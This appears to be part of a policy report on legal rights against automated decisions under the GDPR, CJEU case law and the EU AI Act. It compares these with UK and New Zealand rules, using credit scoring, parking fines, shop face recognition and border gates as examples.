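The 2023 case began when a lender refused a loan to a person identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA for information about the score, but SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have had a duty to explain the score, because the lender generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

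The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22, since banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. It also called the article a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. A regulator can therefore act without waiting for a complaint, which helps people who don't know there was a decision.

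The ruling could reach well beyond banks. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner pointed out that AI systems, like credit agencies, often prepare decisions for somebody else, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. If a supplier sends a shop an alert and the staff almost always throw the person out, a lawyer could argue that the alert is the decision. The argument would be weak against the New Zealand supermarkets, whose staff did not confirm 31% of the alerts. But a high rate of confirmed alerts could mean that staff obey the software or that the software is usually right, so a court would also have to look at how staff check the alerts.

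### The €10 phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with what an explanation has to contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. When she asked for an explanation, the agency gave her information that could not explain the refusal, namely a score that showed very good credit and a statement that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting".

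The CJEU ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

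That is a counterfactual explanation, which, as Freiesleben and colleagues pointed out, can't show that a particular decision was wrong. CK needed to know why the agency had apparently given her one result and the phone company another. The CJEU recognised this and said the agency would have to explain the difference if the Austrian court established that there was one.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The CJEU ruled that an operator that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A country can't exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule, as Austria had. A supplier of face recognition therefore can't refuse every request by saying its algorithm is confidential, at least where Article 22 applies.

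An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, and she was still in court in February 2025. Few people would spend more than five years contesting something as small as a parking fine.

### What three seconds of human review can change

Brief human review can take a decision outside Article 22, because the decision no longer rests solely on automated processing. The prohibition and the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision then no longer apply, and the operator can argue that it doesn't have to explain the logic. The person affected still has the rights to get a copy of their data and have it corrected, along with any rights under national law.

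At three seconds per case, one employee could approve 1,000 parking fines in 50 minutes. If those approvals counted as human decisions, a city could remove Article 22's protection from 1,000 drivers for less than an hour's wages.

*Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, says that processing is automated if it happens "without human intervention". But under guidelines that European regulators agreed in 2018, a token gesture does not count as human intervention. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The law firm DLA Piper advises that reviewers need enough information to challenge the system's output, and that operators should record and analyse the cases in which reviewers overrule it.

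By that test, the review of Dutch parking fines could be meaningful for misread plates but not for drivers who were unloading. Neither CJEU ruling settles how much human involvement is enough, so a driver relying on Article 22 would have to argue about the reviewer's working conditions, which only the city and its contractor know.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act ties its duties to the AI system, so they still apply when a person makes the final decision. Four of its articles matter most here.

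The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that staff be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. In remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera with a watchlist, the operator may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this check for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

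A second check helps more when the two people make different mistakes. Suppose a system produces 500 false matches and each checker wrongly confirms 10% of them. Five false matches get past both checkers if their mistakes are independent, but 50 do if the same lookalikes fool them both. According to the law's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, one of the two may be the person who operates the system, and that person may expect the match to be right.

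Two checkers also wouldn't have helped Rajah or Long, because by the companies' accounts neither case involved a false match.

**Article 26, duties of operators.** Operators must tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, makes or helps to make decisions about them. Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must tell affected workers and their representatives. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires operators to assign trained staff with real authority, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. If the rules had applied to the New Zealand supermarkets, a sign at the entrance could probably have met the duty to inform people, but Solomon would not have learned from it that an alert had led staff to her.

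**Article 50, notice of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.** Operators must inform people exposed to systems that use faces, voices or other biometric data to infer emotions or sort people into groups. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* explains that they may use a written notice, an icon or an announcement, as long as it is clear and accessible. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crimes are exempt. The operator of a European park that used a system to infer visitors' moods from their faces would have to tell them so. Sydney's blue hexagon did not make this very clear. The rule does not cover watchlist cameras that only identify people.

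**Article 86** gives someone subject to a decision the right to ask the operator to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 86* does not contain the word "solely", so human review does not remove this right.

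Article 86 could have been very useful to the British shoppers if it had applied to them. Sainsbury's would have had to tell Rajah that the alert was about somebody else, and B&M would have had to tell Long which incident it was accusing him of. But Article 86 entitles people only to an explanation, not to a new decision. They can complain to a supervisory authority or use the explanation as evidence under another law. The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc points out that people have to use the GDPR instead if it already gives them a right to an explanation.

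### Doors and traffic lights

Article 86 expressly excludes critical infrastructure, which includes road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. In the European Commission's draft examples, *Critical Infrastructure*, an AI system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk because a fault could cause accidents. They also include traffic control that gives some road users priority over others. The operator of such a system will need to have people oversee it, but a pedestrian who always has to wait for lorries can't use Article 86 to demand an explanation.

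There is a reasonable case for excluding individual red lights, since nobody could explain every one to every pedestrian. Excluding the priority rule is harder to defend, because the city could explain that rule once for everybody. The rule is also a policy choice, like the one that favoured shared cars at Amsterdam's charge points.

The high-risk list in Annex III, in the extract reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. In its draft examples on biometrics, the European Commission applies this exclusion to a face scanner at the entrance to a residential area, provided the residents agreed to register and knowingly present themselves. So a tenant could not use Article 86 even if such a scanner repeatedly locked them out.

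In the same draft examples, a camera used to spot banned people at a stadium entrance is also outside the high-risk category if visitors must actively step in front of it to get in, because the system is then not "remote". By this reasoning, a shop with a camera in the ceiling would need the two-person check, but a shop that made every customer stop and face a camera might not. That would be strange, because the second shop would interfere more with its customers. They would at least know about the camera, which is presumably the reason for the distinction, but not whether they were on the list or why.

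Simple rules can fall outside the Act too. In its draft examples on *Migration, asylum and border control management*, the European Commission says that a rules engine is not an AI system on its own. The calculation that can label a traveller with no recorded exit as an overstayer is a rule of that kind. Article 22 of the GDPR is broader here because it covers automated processing with or without AI.

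### What applies now and what has to wait

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most of the rules for high-risk AI systems, which had been due to start in August 2026. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment, covered in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, took effect on 27 July, just before the original start date.

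| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| GDPR, including Article 22 | In force since 2018 |
| Notice of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight and operators' duties for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| The same for AI in regulated products, such as safety components of lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
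| Older AI components of large EU databases | 31 December 2030 |

Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) emphasises that the transparency duties kept their original date. The last row includes the Entry/Exit System, so travellers may have to wait longest for the AI Act's protection, even though the system is already in full use at borders.

The Omnibus postponed three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in another chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But one of the postponed sections contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so an operator could reply to a request today that no system is legally high-risk yet. A court might reject that argument if someone brought a case.

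Many older systems may stay exempt for longer. Under the amended transitional rules, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, the new duties apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date. Systems used by public authorities and EU databases have special deadlines. According to the Omnibus's preamble, the exemption covers a whole model, not just the units already sold. If a supplier lawfully sells the first unit of a shop camera system in November 2027, it could still sell the same model in 2029 without any of the new duties. This gives suppliers a reason to avoid major redesigns, even though newer face recognition algorithms make far fewer mistakes.

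Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. Companies could then rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision, which would make it easier to automate decisions about customers. People would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* still showed the original article in force in September 2026.

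### Four decisions under these rules

The table shows who would have a legal duty to the person affected by each of the four decisions if all four took place in the EU. It includes duties under ordinary administrative and border law.

| Decision | Notice | Reasons | Hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttled charge point | The charge point operator, about its use of personal data | Nobody under Article 22 or 86 | Nobody under either article |
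| Parking fine | The municipality, in the fine | The municipality | The municipality, then a court |
| Shop alert | The shop, usually on a sign | The shop, once Article 86 covers its system | Nobody, unless Article 22 applies |
| Refused border gate | The border authority | The border authority, if an officer refuses entry | An appeal body, if an officer refuses entry |

Software alone decides how fast a car charges at a charge point, but a slower charge seldom affects anyone as much as a refused loan, so Article 22 probably doesn't apply. The AI Act doesn't help either. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component to leave out systems that only optimise performance or improve efficiency, as smart charging mostly does. Even if a charge point did count as high-risk infrastructure, Article 86 would exclude it. A driver stranded by a slow charge would have to complain to the operator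 or rely on contract law.

The driver with the parking fine has the best protection, mostly from older law. A fine has legal effects, so the authority must justify it and consider an objection, whether or not software was involved. Article 22 would add an explanation of the automated process if the human check turned out to be a formality. The AI Act adds little, because reading number plates is not biometric identification and Annex III does not include parking enforcement.

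A private shop has no general duty to hold a hearing before it asks someone to leave because of a face recognition alert. The shopper can ask for the data, demand a correction, and complain to the data protection authority, which may decide that the shop had no right to scan faces. That decision could help more people than an individual appeal would. If staff really check each match, Article 22 of the GDPR probably doesn't apply. Article 86 of the AI Act won't clearly apply before December 2027, or perhaps later if the system is an old model.

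When an automated border gate stays shut, the traveller usually goes to an officer, so the gate's refusal alone may not be significant enough for Article 22 of the GDPR. If the officer then refuses entry, border law requires written reasons and allows an appeal. The European Commission's draft treats live face recognition that identifies people at borders as high-risk, but excludes checks on the authenticity of travel documents. It is less clear whether a gate that only compares a traveller's face with a passport photo is high-risk, because it verifies an identity at a border. A traveller with a missing exit record would do better to use the Entry/Exit System's correction procedure.

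### Britain and New Zealand

The UK moved away from the EU's approach when its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Most automated decisions with significant effects are now lawful without a special exception, provided that the operator informs people, lets them make their case, and offers human intervention and a way to contest the decision. These rules would make it easier for a British council to automate a parking fine, if parking law also allowed it.

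The Act defines a solely automated decision more clearly than the GDPR does, as one with no meaningful human involvement, so a council can't avoid the safeguards by having someone approve decisions without considering them. The Act also keeps tighter limits on automated decisions that use sensitive data, including face recognition. Sainsbury's could still argue that its managers' checks are meaningful. The AI Act's two-person check and Article 86 do not apply in Britain.

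New Zealand's Biometric Processing Privacy Code took effect in November 2025, and organisations already using biometrics had until August 2026 to comply. An organisation must show that its use of biometrics is effective and proportionate, adopt safeguards, and tell people about the biometric use, including whether there is an alternative. The code also restricts using biometrics to infer emotions and some other personal characteristics.

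These duties begin before any decision and still apply when staff check a match. They fit the case of a shop better than Article 22 does, because the shop has to justify the whole system and the shopper doesn't have to prove that a machine decided. But the code gives someone like Solomon no special right to a quick hearing in the shop. She would still have to ask for her information, complain to the Privacy Commissioner or go to a tribunal.

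### Should more people be able to contest decisions?

The main argument for wider rights is that a wrongful fine costs a driver the same whether or not somebody glanced at a photograph first, so the right to contest it should not depend on that glance. Most objections to Dutch parking fines succeed, so a hearing can correct many mistakes that human review misses. Wider rights would also remove the incentive to hire token reviewers.

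Hearings seem affordable for Dutch parking fines, although operators object that they are expensive. If each of the roughly 600,000 objections a year took 20 minutes at €50 an hour, hearings would cost about €10 million, or €2.50 for each of 4 million fines. Even at an hour each, they would cost €7.50 per fine, and the driver pays up to €78.80 towards enforcement. A small shop with no legal department would find hearings harder, but it could start by having a second employee check the picture.

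People may also lie, or use requests to learn how to evade a system. This is a good reason to withhold similarity scores and other customers' pictures, but not the date of an alleged theft. The CJEU's solution for trade secrets could also work here. A regulator would see the information withheld from the shopper.

A more serious objection is that individual rights mostly help people confident enough to use them, as Amsterdam's civil servants feared. Legislators could respond by requiring operators to look for other victims whenever they uphold a complaint, and to refund those people or correct the decisions about them automatically. The law could also require operators to notify people without being asked, as the Rite Aid order would. Neither duty would help if the operator didn't know whom it had harmed.

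Some decisions are too minor for a hearing. If every driver could appeal when a car charges slowly, the appeals would probably cost more than the electricity. The size of the harm would be a better test of what recourse people should get than whether a human took part in the decision. Drivers using a charge point would get a published rule and a working phone number, while anyone fined, accused of theft or refused entry would get a prompt hearing.
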